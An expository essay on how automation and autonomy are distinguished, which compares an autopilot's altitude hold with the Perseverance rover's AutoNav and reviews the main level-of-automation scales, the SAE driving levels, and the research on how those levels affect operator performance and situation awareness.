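# Automated and autonomous agents: how they are told apart and how levels of autonomy classify them

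## Agents, automation and the work left to people

People in human factors engineering, the study of how people and machines work together, have long ranked machines by how much of a task the machine does and how much it leaves to a person. Designers use these rankings for aircraft, cars and, more recently, AI agents. Some researchers think these rankings miss something important. Comparing an autopilot that holds an altitude with a rover that has to find its own way across Mars is a fair way to test that view.

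Altitude hold is one of an autopilot's simpler functions. The pilot presses a key, and the system takes the current height, to the nearest 10 feet, as its reference and keeps the aircraft there. Garmin's *Altitude Hold Mode (ALT)* (2026), a page from a pilot's manual, describes a green "ALT" in a status box that shows when the mode is active. The pilot can see this box and can take the controls at any time.

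People cannot steer the Perseverance rover, which has been on Mars since February 2021, in real time. Mars is on average about 225 million kilometers away, and the communication delay is too long, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from NASA JPL, the laboratory that runs the mission. Human planners study images of the terrain, choose waypoints that are usually no more than 100 meters apart, and send the plan to the rover. Between waypoints, a program called AutoNav builds 3D maps of the surroundings, flags hazards and charts a route. The rover has covered 90 percent of its total distance this way, according to Popular Science's *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover sets distance record*. In the summer of 2023, it drove 759 meters to cross a boulder field that was 520 meters wide in a straight line. NASA attributes much of the extra distance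 to AutoNav steering around rocks that the planners could not see in orbital images.

How much of a task a machine does is a poor guide to how autonomous it is. An autopilot's altitude hold does its whole task, and the pilot has no part in it while the mode is on. A rover does only part of its task, because people on Earth decide where it should go and usually mark out the route in steps. Yet few people would call the autopilot the more autonomous of the two.

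The difference lies partly in what the designers could know beforehand. An engineer can write down in advance what the system should do about an altitude error, which is a single number, but not the way through that boulder field. People also come to rely on the machines differently. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, observe that a pilot sets heading and altitude much as someone picks a floor in an elevator, because the autopilot's function is rigid and easy to check. They suggest that the same pilot would recoil from flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted human wingman, though the pilot's life depends on a sophisticated machine in both cases. They report no data for this thought experiment, but it illustrates the worry that the pilot cannot verify beforehand what the drone will do. The pilot can also take over from the autopilot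 at once, while the rover's planners cannot intervene at all during a drive.

People set the goal for both machines, which matters for any definition of autonomy that requires an agent to form its own goals.

### The basic terms

Both machines are agents. The usual definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook of artificial intelligence, which defines an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser, in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, point out that if receiving any input counts as sensing and producing any output counts as acting, every computer program is an agent. They propose a tighter test, under which the system must act over a period of time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program fails this test because it runs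 once and its output does not normally change what it reads next. They accept that a thermostat passes, and altitude hold presumably would too. For most purposes the loose sense is enough, and an agent is whatever senses its surroundings and acts on them, which in this literature is usually a machine or a program.

Under the standard definition, which Parasuraman and Riley gave in 1997, automation is a machine agent, usually a computer, carrying out a function that a human used to carry out. The glossary of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes the definition with its corollary: "What is considered automation will therefore change with time." For example, human planners chose the waypoints for Mars rovers for 28 years. In December 2025 a generative AI model chose them for two of Perseverance's drives, of 210 and 246 meters, so under the 1997 definition choosing waypoints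 became automation for those drives. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them.

The definition covers both AutoNav's work between the waypoints, when it took over from human drivers, and altitude hold, when it took over from a pilot, so it does not distinguish between the two machines. Some later definitions blur the distinction further. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a design standard, defines automation as a device accomplishing a function independently, but other writers reserve independence for autonomy.

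Engineers and journalists often use "automation" and "autonomy" as synonyms. The National Academies, for example, write "fully automated (i.e., autonomous)". *Although Autonomous Cars Are Not Yet Manufactured, Their Acceptance Already Is* reports a 2019 search of one scientific library that found 3,824 uses of "autonomous vehicle" and 1,942 of "automated vehicle" for what is largely the same technology. The engineer David Kaber (2026), in *Unmanned Systems Research and a Framework of Autonomous and Automated Agents*, distinguishes automated from autonomous agents, while Lyons and colleagues hold that the distinction depends on the observer.

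Function allocation is the decision about which parts of a task go to a person and which to a machine. In its classic form, proposed by the psychologist Paul Fitts in 1951, the designer lists the essential functions and decides whether a human operator or a machine should perform each one. The method is known as the Fitts list or, less respectfully, as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object that this comparison has always judged people by the standards of machines, which makes the human look like a fallible component. A more practical objection is that a list of separate strengths does not explain how the person and the machine will work together once the task is divided. Scales of levels of automation rank the possible divisions.

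Supervisory control is a common way to divide work between people and automation. A person sets the goals, monitors progress, and diagnoses problems and intervenes when things don't go as planned. The automation handles the moment-to-moment control. The pilot with altitude hold engaged is a supervisor in this sense, and so are the rover's planners, although they supervise from another planet and after a delay.

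### Why the work changes and does not go away

Automating a function can create new work for people. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument for this, chiefly with plants in the process industries in mind. Bainbridge wrote that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable tries to design the operator out, but can automate only what the designer knows how to specify. The operator keeps the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support for any of them, and must also check that the automation is working and take over when it is not.

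People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance from around 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for longer than about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if it is faster and takes more factors into account. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if the company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgment should now decide whether to accept the results.

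Regulators nonetheless count on monitoring. An FAA memorandum on certifying autopilots expects the crew to be aware when the autopilot is not performing a function safely and to correct it in time, and it cites guidelines under which at least one pilot should monitor the aircraft and the autopilot at all times. If the vigilance studies carry over to the cockpit, no pilot can do this unaided on a long and quiet flight. (They may carry over imperfectly, since a pilot has other things to do than stare at one dial.)

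Bainbridge's remedy was alarms, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", though she saw that someone would then have to notice when the alarm system failed. Alarms can also go off falsely, and Parasuraman and Riley attribute much of the neglect of automation to this. They say it often happens because whoever set the threshold ignored how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 checks, and an alarm that never misses it also goes off falsely once in 100 checks. About 100 of every 101 alarms will then be false, so an operator who learns to ignore them is not being unreasonable.

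The second duty, taking over, is harder for operators who rarely practice it. They lose physical skill and the knowledge they need to work out a response to an unusual problem. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the most spending on operator training.

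Her paper reports no experiment, and some of its evidence is anecdote. She knew of one plant where the managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. But her central claim has lasted. Lyons and colleagues, reviewing the field almost four decades later, write that automation often turns the person into a supervisor and makes the job considerably more complex. Parasuraman and Riley use the term automation "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain.

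### Awareness, workload and being out of the loop

Researchers describe what happens to the supervisor with a few terms that recur throughout the field.

Situation awareness, as the engineer Mica Endsley defined it in 1988, means perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding their meaning and projecting their status into the near future. It takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They gained mainly predictions and half-made decisions that they could use later, rather than readings. An operator called to an automated process by an alarm starts without these predictions and decisions.

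Workload is the demand that a task makes on a person's attention, memory and hands. Typical sources, according to Kaber, include long sequences of steps, the need to remember things along the way, several tasks at once, time pressure and difficult manipulations. Reducing workload is a main selling point of automation, and the FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter for pilots, introduces the autopilot as a system that can significantly reduce workload in critical phases of flight. Automation can also increase workload. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a system performed worse with a computer aid than without one. The operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

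The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who only watch a machine. They are slower to notice that something has gone wrong and slower to understand it once they do. For example, an expert process operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, whereas a novice overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. A former expert who has spent some years monitoring may take over and set the process swinging too. The operator then can't easily tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or only a clumsy correction. The extra corrections also add to the workload at a bad time, because the operator has probably taken over in response to a problem.

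### Two questions for the designer

The classification of agents therefore has a practical use. Designers must decide what information an agent must give people and when it must return control to them, and the right choices depend on what the agent relies on people to do.

For altitude hold, a green "ALT" may tell pilots nearly everything they need to know, as long as they know what the mode does. But Singapore's civil aviation authority, CAAS (2018), warns that crews in highly automated aircraft can lose track of which mode they are in, and that this often leads them to mismanage the aircraft's energy (its speed and height). In the worst case, the crew does not know the automation exists. Hollnagel and Dekker give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal accidents and carried software, unknown to its pilots, that pushed the nose down. A rover chooses among paths its planners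 did not specify, so they need to know why it chose the one it did. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes a tool that shows them this after a drive.

Whether a person can usefully take control when something fails depends largely on how much time there is. Bainbridge argued that if a process is simple and cheap to shut down, the automation should just shut it down. An aircraft in flight cannot be shut down, so something or someone has to stabilize it. If a failure unfolds over several minutes, a person may be able to work out what is happening and act. If it unfolds in seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, handing control to a person is no safeguard. The response has to be automatic and reliable, and if nobody can build such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the plant.

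Perseverance is at the far end of this range. It has no one to hand over to while it is moving, so its designers have to decide how far it may go before people review what it has done. By 2023 its longest drive without human review was 699.9 meters, about twice the farthest it had then gone in a single day. In *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*, Verma (2026) describes a newer program that compares pictures from the ground with pictures from orbit, so the rover can work out its own position at the end of a drive and travel farther before it needs help from Earth.

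## The scales that rank levels of automation

Fitts's list assigns each function to either the person or the machine. In practice the two often share a function, for example when a program suggests a route and a person decides whether to take it. Since the 1970s researchers have built scales that rank these shared arrangements by how much the machine does. They measure the machine's share in different ways, so the same system can rank in the middle of one scale and near the top of another.

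### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known scale came from work on underwater robots. In the 1970s, divers were reaching depths at which their work became too dangerous, and nobody could yet build a robot to do unfamiliar seabed jobs by itself. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the compromise, a remotely operated vehicle with a computer that does part of the operator's work. One experimental arm could unscrew a nut without help once the operator had put it in place, and it returned control when the nut came free. The operator could interrupt the arm by pulling on the control stick.

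Sheridan and Verplank ranked the ways in which a person and a computer can share a decision. Their original table filled three pages, and most later writers use a condensed version:

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Finds the options, chooses and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Cuts the list down to a few options | Chooses among the few and acts |
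| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
| 5 | Recommends one option and carries it out if the human approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Chooses an option and carries it out unless the human objects within a set time | Can veto until the time is up |
| 7 | Chooses and acts, then always reports | Learns afterwards what happened |
| 8 | Chooses and acts, and reports only on request | Has to ask |
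| 9 | Chooses and acts, and reports only if it decides to | Learns what the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | Nothing |

The steps on the scale differ in kind. From level 2 to level 4, the computer narrows the choice. If the human does nothing, the action waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 to level 9, only the computer's reporting changes, so an engineer could raise a system from 7 to 8 by switching off its routine messages, without automating anything more.

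A rank on this scale also applies to a particular decision, so one machine can have several ranks. With altitude hold, for example, the pilot alone chooses the height, which is level 1. The system then makes many small corrections to keep the aircraft there, without asking about them or reporting each one, which puts those decisions near the top of the scale.

### Endsley and Kaber's ten levels

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Mica Endsley and David Kaber built a scale by assigning each of four control functions to the human, the computer or both. The functions are monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it. Endsley and Kaber intended the intermediate levels to keep operators involved enough to know what was going on. They meant the scale to cover a wide range of mental and physical tasks,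 and they tested it with thirty people in a simulated control task.

They gave each level a name:

| Level | Name | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2 | Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3 | Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4 | Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
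| 5 | Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6 | Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7 | Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8 | Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9 | Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10 | Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Altitude hold fits level 3 because the pilot thinks of a height and selects it, and the computer does the flying. Altitude hold therefore gets a single rank here, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's scale ranks the choice of height and the corrections that maintain it separately.

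The order of the levels is partly a judgment call. Between level 6 (blended decision making) and level 7 (rigid system), the computer takes over generating options completely, but the human regains sole charge of selecting one. At level 8 the computer does all the selecting, and the human again helps generate options. Whether a rigid system is "more automated" than blended decision making depends on whether you think generating options matters more than choosing among them. A designer who cares mostly about who makes the final choice could reasonably swap the two.

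The scale also omits most of the possible arrangements. Four functions with three possible assignments each give 81 combinations, and the scale has ten. Many of the other 71 would be too odd for anyone to build, but some are common. For example, a program that only gives advice, such as one that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor, has no exact place on the scale, because the computer carries out at least part of the action at every level above manual control.

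Endsley and Kaber's table also has no level at which the computer decides and the human does the physical work. This gap matters to a designer who works only from the table, because such jobs are not rare. In *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues (2022) used a large survey of German workers to study machines and software that give people instructions, and they report that a substantial part of workplace automation takes this form. They warn against jobs in which technology controls people too closely and leaves them with high demands and few resources.

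### Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's four stages

A year later Sheridan, now with two other authors, gave up the idea that one number could describe a system. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four types of function that a machine can take over:

- **Information acquisition:** gathering data, as a radar does when it finds an aircraft's position.
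- **Information analysis:** working out what the data mean, for example by projecting the aircraft's path a few minutes ahead.
- **Decision and action selection:** choosing what to do.
- **Action implementation:** doing it.

Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system can have four different levels. These separate levels can describe the worker who takes instructions from a machine, where decisions are highly automated and actions are automated little or not at all. They can also describe the diagnosis program, which may be highly automated in its analysis, moderately automated in its decisions and not automated at all in treating the patient.

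The four stages divide the work differently from Endsley and Kaber's four functions, although the lists look alike. Endsley and Kaber put gathering and interpreting information together under monitoring, and they split the decision into generating options and selecting one. Parasuraman and colleagues separate gathering from interpreting and treat the decision as one stage. If a weather display that only showed storms starts to predict them, its level of information analysis changes in the 2000 model. Its level on the 1999 scale may stay the same, because a person and a computer both monitored before the change and still do.

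The 2000 model is also less precise outside the decision stage. For that stage it uses the condensed version of the 1978 levels, so "level 6" has a definite meaning. The other stages only have a continuum from low to high. Suppose one display highlights the aircraft most likely to need attention and another hides all the others. The second is presumably more automated, since the controller can no longer see what the computer has left out, but two engineers could easily disagree about how much more.

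Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers choose a level as well as describe one. Their main criterion is how the type and level of automation affect the people who work with it. Secondary criteria include how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. For example, a designer might start with a high level of decision automation because it saves the operator effort, find that the operator would then lose track of the situation, and choose a lower one. The designer would have reason to go lower still if the system were unreliable or its mistakes could have serious consequences.

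They call this an objective basis for deciding what to automate. I think some of the inputs are objective, since experiments can measure workload or error rates, but the model has no rule for weighing them against each other, such as how much awareness to give up for a given reduction in effort. Two designers could apply the model correctly to the same data and still choose different levels.

### One tool on three scales

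A tool for air traffic controllers might detect that two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other and pick a resolution, such as having one of them climb 2,000 feet. It then sends the instruction to the aircraft unless the controller vetoes it within 30 seconds.

If a computer chooses an action and carries it out unless a human objects within a limited time, it is at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, almost by definition.

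The tool ranks at level 9, supervisory control, on Endsley and Kaber's scale. The controller and the tool both monitor the traffic, and the tool generates the resolutions, selects one and implements it. The controller's veto doesn't lower the rank, because a controller who lets the instruction go out has only monitored. If the controller chooses a different resolution, the human has made the selection, and the system drops to something like level 5 for that conflict. The tool would rank at level 8 if controllers routinely added their own resolutions for it to choose from.

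The model of Parasuraman and colleagues gives the tool a separate level for each function. Information acquisition and analysis are both highly automated, since the tool collects the positions and predicts the conflict. Decision selection is at level 6. The level of action implementation depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the task. It is high if the task ends when the instruction goes out, but lower if the task includes the climb itself, which a pilot may still have to carry out.

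Small changes to the design show how differently the two ten-level scales behave:

| What the tool does with its chosen resolution | Sheridan and Verplank | Endsley and Kaber |
|---|---|---|
| Sends it only if the controller approves it, and lets the controller substitute another | 5 | 6 |
| Sends it unless the controller vetoes it within 30 seconds | 6 | 9 |
| Sends it at once and then tells the controller | 7 | 9, or 10 if the controller can no longer step in |
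| Sends it at once and tells the controller only on request | 8 | 9, or 10 if the controller can no longer step in |

Replacing approval with a veto moves the tool up one rank on the first scale and three on the second. Cutting back the reports moves it up one rank on the first scale but may not move it on the second. No table could reliably convert ranks between the scales, because each scale gives different ranks to some tools that share a rank on the other.

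The numbers also give only the order of the levels. Level 6 is not twice as automated as level 3, and the step from 5 to 6 may not be as large as the step from 6 to 7. A 6 therefore doesn't mean "60 percent automated", and averaging a system's ranks on two scales doesn't give a meaningful result. The scales agree at the ends, where a human or a computer does everything, which probably makes the numbers in between look more comparable than they are.

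None of the three scales records how long the controller has to veto a proposal, which may matter more to the controller than the tool's rank. A controller with five minutes to object can study the proposal, so the tool works much like one that asks for approval. With three seconds, the controller may not finish reading it, and the veto is nearly useless. Yet both tools are at level 6. A longer wait also has a drawback, because the aircraft keep moving. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each get 8 nautical miles closer in 30 seconds.

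### The SAE levels for driving

The best-known levels of automation apply only to road vehicles. SAE International, an association of transport engineers, defines them in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. The April 2021 edition is still current in 2026. The International Organization for Standardization publishes a technically equivalent text under the same title (ISO/SAE, 2021) and has marked it for revision, so the definitions may change.

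The document divides up what it calls the dynamic driving task. This consists of steering, controlling speed, and watching for objects and events and responding to them. A further duty is the fallback, which means taking over the driving or bringing the vehicle to a safe stop when the system can't continue. The level depends on who has each duty, and on whether the system works only under set conditions, such as certain roads, speeds or weather:

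| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Set conditions only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | No |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A user who stays ready to respond | Yes |
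| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | No |

Levels 2 and 3 differ in who monitors the road. At level 2 the car may steer and keep its speed for an hour, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At level 3 the user may stop watching but must respond to a request to take over or to an obvious failure such as a broken suspension. At level 4 the system handles the fallback instead of the user, so a passenger can sleep.

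Automatic emergency braking doesn't count towards any level, because it intervenes only briefly and doesn't change the driver's job. One car can have features at several levels, such as adaptive cruise control at level 1, a traffic-jam feature at level 3 and automated valet parking at level 4. Its level at any moment is that of the feature in use.

These levels describe what the manufacturer intends. SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level, because the level expresses the roles that the designer expects the user and the system to play. A level 3 user who falls asleep is still officially responsible for being ready to take over. A prototype designed for level 4 stays at level 4 even while a test driver supervises it and sometimes intervenes. This keeps the definitions clear, but a buyer or regulator needs evidence beyond the level itself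 to judge whether the car can perform its role.

A higher level does not mean better technology. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at level 4 for decades, because nothing unexpected is likely to get in their way. A level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. SAE International accepts that the division of roles and the driving conditions are separate dimensions, and says it combined them into one set of levels for simplicity. An accurate description of a feature at levels 1 to 4 therefore has to include both its level and the conditions in which it operates.

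The document describes the levels as nominal, meaning that they are labels rather than ranks, and it rules out fractions such as 2.5. This seems slightly inconsistent with names that run from "no" through "partial" and "high" to "full". The user does have fewer duties during a drive as the level rises, so the levels are ordered in that respect. But a higher level does not mean that a system is better or more sophisticated, or that a person can regain control faster. A level 3 system must disengage immediately when the user asks, whereas a level 4 or 5 system may delay, for example until the car is through a tight curve.

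The air traffic tool shows how much the fallback matters. Its description specifies that the controller may veto a resolution, but not what the controller must do if the tool breaks down or meets a conflict it can't resolve. The arrangement resembles level 3 or below if the controller has to step in, and level 4 if the tool can keep the aircraft apart by some backup method. Either arrangement is compatible with a rank of 6 or 9 on the older scales.

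SAE International also avoids the word "autonomous", for two reasons. First, robotics researchers long used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently, but people came to use it for any automated system. This broader use obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help, such as data from other vehicles or from the road, in which case "cooperative" would be a better description. Second, in law, autonomy means the capacity for self-governance. SAE says even the most advanced driving systems lack this capacity because they run on algorithms and obey their users' commands.

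### Whose goals the machine pursues

All four scales describe how work is divided between a person and a machine. They count different parts of the work, but in each case the task has already been set. SAE International explicitly excludes the choice of destination and the timing of the trip from the driving task. A level 5 car could drive anywhere a typical human driver could, but a person would still choose the destination.

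The other scales also leave out who sets the goal. A computer at Sheridan and Verplank's level 10 decides everything about how to resolve a conflict between two aircraft, but its rank doesn't depend on who decided that aircraft should stay apart. Endsley and Kaber's "generating options" means generating ways to reach a goal, and their table has no column for setting the goal. The four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues don't include setting the goal either.

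Even writers who distinguish automation from autonomy may do so by how work is divided between human and machine. Niehaus and colleagues say the two are not equivalent, and they count a system as autonomous only if it needs no human input or guidance. A system at the top of either ten-level scale would seem to pass that test, whether it formed its own goals or received them from its designers in advance.

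Suppose the company that makes the air traffic tool secretly tuned it to favor one airline, so that when one of that airline's flights conflicts with another airline's, the other flight has to turn or climb. The controllers believe the tool is minimizing delay for everyone. The tool still picks a resolution and waits 30 seconds for a veto, so it remains at level 6 on one scale and level 9 on the other.

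## Whether levels of automation predict how people perform

A designer could put up with a scale that ignores whose goals a machine pursues, as long as a system's rank predicted how well people would work with it. The argument for choosing a level of automation on this basis goes roughly as follows:

1. Designers can rank the possible versions of a system by how much each one automates.
2. A version's rank predicts how well the person and the machine perform together, how hard the person has to work and how much situation awareness the person keeps.
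3. Designers can therefore choose a level by its predicted effects.

The third step also requires that the predictions hold for the people who will use the system and be precise enough to decide between the options. A rule that holds for students in a laboratory may fail for air traffic controllers. And a designer can't decide whether to make a change knowing only that it will help in one way and hurt in another.

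### Ranking the options

Two designs are easy to rank if one automates at least as much as the other at every stage. Linda Onnasch and colleagues relied on this in a 2014 meta-analysis that became the center of the later debate. Using the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues' model, they gave a design a higher "degree of automation" if it reached a higher level within a stage, automated a later stage, or both. For example, a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft and recommends how to resolve them has a higher degree of automation than one that only predicts them.

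Other pairs have no obvious order. Suppose one tool analyzes the traffic thoroughly but recommends nothing, while another makes crude predictions and lists every instruction the controller could give. The first has the higher level at an early stage, but the second automates a later stage. Onnasch and colleagues accept that nobody could rank such a pair without a common unit for stages and levels, and they doubt that anyone can devise one. This doesn't affect their results, because none of the studies they pooled compared designs like these, but a designer may well have to choose between two such tools.

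Several airlines that had trained pilots with a simple ladder of levels ran into a similar problem. After some experience, they concluded that the ladder "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist", according to a 2013 FAA working group report quoted by Jamieson and Skraaning in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Pilots can engage the autopilot, the automatic throttle, the flight management system and the flight director (which displays steering commands for the pilot to follow) separately or in combination. If each of the four is either on or off, there are 16 combinations, and a ladder that adds one feature at a time includes only five of them. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

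Jamieson and Skraaning report the same difficulty in process plants, where operators work with a mix of controllers, scripts and automatic protections. They object that giving each stage or function its own scale, as the 2000 model does, risks producing a separate description of every arrangement, with no general predictions for designers to use. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018) summarizes a related view from Christopher Miller, that levels are only an attempt to describe a many-dimensional space with fewer dimensions.

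The first premise therefore holds for some sets of options but not others. Researchers can still test the second premise by choosing conditions that differ only in the amount of automation.

### The 1999 experiment

Endsley and Kaber were among the first to test how people perform across a whole scale of automation levels. They had 30 people work through simulation trials at various levels. The automation failed several times, so the study measured how well people recovered from failures as well as how well they did when everything worked.

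People benefited most when the computer implemented the chosen action, but only under normal conditions. When the automation failed, people who had not been implementing actions themselves recovered worse. One would expect this pattern from Bainbridge's argument about unpracticed operators.

The other results fit a ranking less well. When the human and the computer generated options together, performance was significantly worse than when either did so alone. Levels 3, 5 and 7 of Endsley and Kaber's scale differ only in who generates the options: the human at level 3, both at level 5 and the computer at level 7. If the result applies at those levels, performance falls from level 3 to level 5 and rises again at level 7.

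Automating the choice among options also lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. The out-of-the-loop problem would suggest lower awareness, since a person who no longer chooses has less reason to follow what is going on. Perhaps people who didn't have to choose had more attention left for watching the process.

The experiment supports a weaker version of the second premise. Knowing which functions the computer handled helped to predict how well people performed, but the effects didn't rise or fall steadily with the level of automation. The experiment tested only 30 people on one task, so it doesn't show how far either pattern holds elsewhere.

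### Pooling eighteen studies

By 2013, Onnasch and colleagues could combine 18 experiments that had compared different degrees of automation, including the 1999 one. The original papers rarely reported effect sizes, so the team ranked each experiment's conditions instead, first by degree of automation, with manual control at zero, and then by outcome. Two conditions tied on outcome unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

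They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. It compares the conditions in pairs and counts how often the more automated one also has the higher outcome. A tau of +1 means that the two rankings agree completely, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. A tau near zero means that there is no consistent pattern. The averages across studies were:

| Outcome | Studies | Average tau | One-tailed p |
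|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance when the person takes over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

More automation tended to improve performance while the automation worked and worsen it after the automation failed. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the analogy in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* as "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". In eight of the nine studies that measured both kinds of performance, the correlation between automation and performance was more favorable for routine work than for takeovers. In the ninth, both correlations were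 zero.

Automation's benefit to routine performance is much better established than its costs. The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which test for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests, which test for effects in both directions, would double each p-value, and only the result for routine performance would stay below the usual threshold of 0.05. Some studies did find effects opposite to those predicted. Situation awareness fell with automation in five studies, showed no pattern in four and rose in two, both by Endsley and Kaber. Workload fell in six studies, showed no pattern in four and rose in two.

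One of those two was the 1999 experiment, which Onnasch and colleagues gave a correlation of +0.80 for workload. This seems to conflict with Endsley and Kaber's report that workload was lower when the computer made the choice. A single correlation across all the levels may be a poor summary of an experiment in which different functions had different effects.

The correlations also don't measure how large the effects are, so a tau of +0.51 doesn't mean that automation improved performance by 51 percent. Because of the way the team assigned ranks, a tiny but significant difference counts as much as a large one, and a real difference that a small experiment failed to detect counts as a tie.

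Onnasch and colleagues' most practical finding comes from six studies that compared systems on either side of the boundary between analyzing information and choosing an action. In these studies, the level of automation had an average correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The team concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if having to take over from the automation is a serious concern. They rejected the advice that medium levels are best, because each step up seemed to bring some benefit and some risk.

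The −0.90 figure calls for some caution because, going by the figures for individual studies, only two of the six measured takeover performance. Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had worked on both. The risk could plausibly rise sharply at the boundary, since people who make a choice themselves tend to remember more about the situation, but two related experiments are weak evidence for a general design rule.

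### Kaber's doubts and the first replies

In 2018, the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published Kaber's position paper on the assumptions behind types and levels of automation, along with a set of replies. His doubts are more interesting than an outsider's would be because he had helped build one of the main scales.

He was troubled that individual experiments on levels of automation gave inconsistent results. He also suspected that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems, where teamwork and trust matter too. If researchers could not connect what they observed to the theory, he wrote, the theory would have little value for design. A summary of the issue in EE World Online lists other criticisms he discussed, such as that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome.

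Christopher Wickens, a co-author of the meta-analysis, addresses the inconsistent results in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He argues that researchers can meet some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying the trade-off model in some respects and elaborating it in others. According to Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, part of Wickens's point was that people's responses can change abruptly between one degree of automation and the next. Experiments could then produce different results because only some of them cross the boundary where responses change. This would preserve the idea of degrees of automation, but there is currently little evidence for the boundary beyond those two takeover studies.

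Despite his doubts, Kaber wanted to keep the levels. Jamieson and Skraaning report two reasons, the first being that the levels are handy. They ask how handy a model can be if it predicts poorly, and whether anyone should encourage its use in designing systems where mistakes can kill. Kaber could answer that a scale may help designers list their options even if it predicts nothing, but that wouldn't support choosing a level by its expected effects.

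His second reason was that researchers shouldn't discard the levels before they have something better. Jamieson and Skraaning consider this a bad argument that slows the search for alternatives. They seem right that a false prediction can be worse than none, because a designer who knows there is no reliable rule will presumably test a prototype more carefully. But a designer with no time for a prototype may still do better with a weak prediction than with none. Whether the levels give false predictions or merely weak ones depends on the evidence from real workplaces.

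Kaber wanted more detailed levels that include how people respond to each division of work. In his example, the SAE levels for driving, each level would include a description of the driver's performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal driving and when something goes wrong. With three outcomes in two conditions, a scale of ten levels would need 60 predictions for a single task, and possibly another 60 for less experienced operators.

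Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone will collect that much data. They quote Price, who wrote in 1985 that the data on human performance needed for function allocation did not exist "and they probably never will". They also suspect that the concepts are flawed in a way that refining them won't fix. Thomas Sheridan, who co-wrote the original ten-level scale, went further in his reply. EE World Online quotes him suggesting that a science of function allocation may be unachievable, and that large systems will mostly remain a matter of experience, art, and trial and error.

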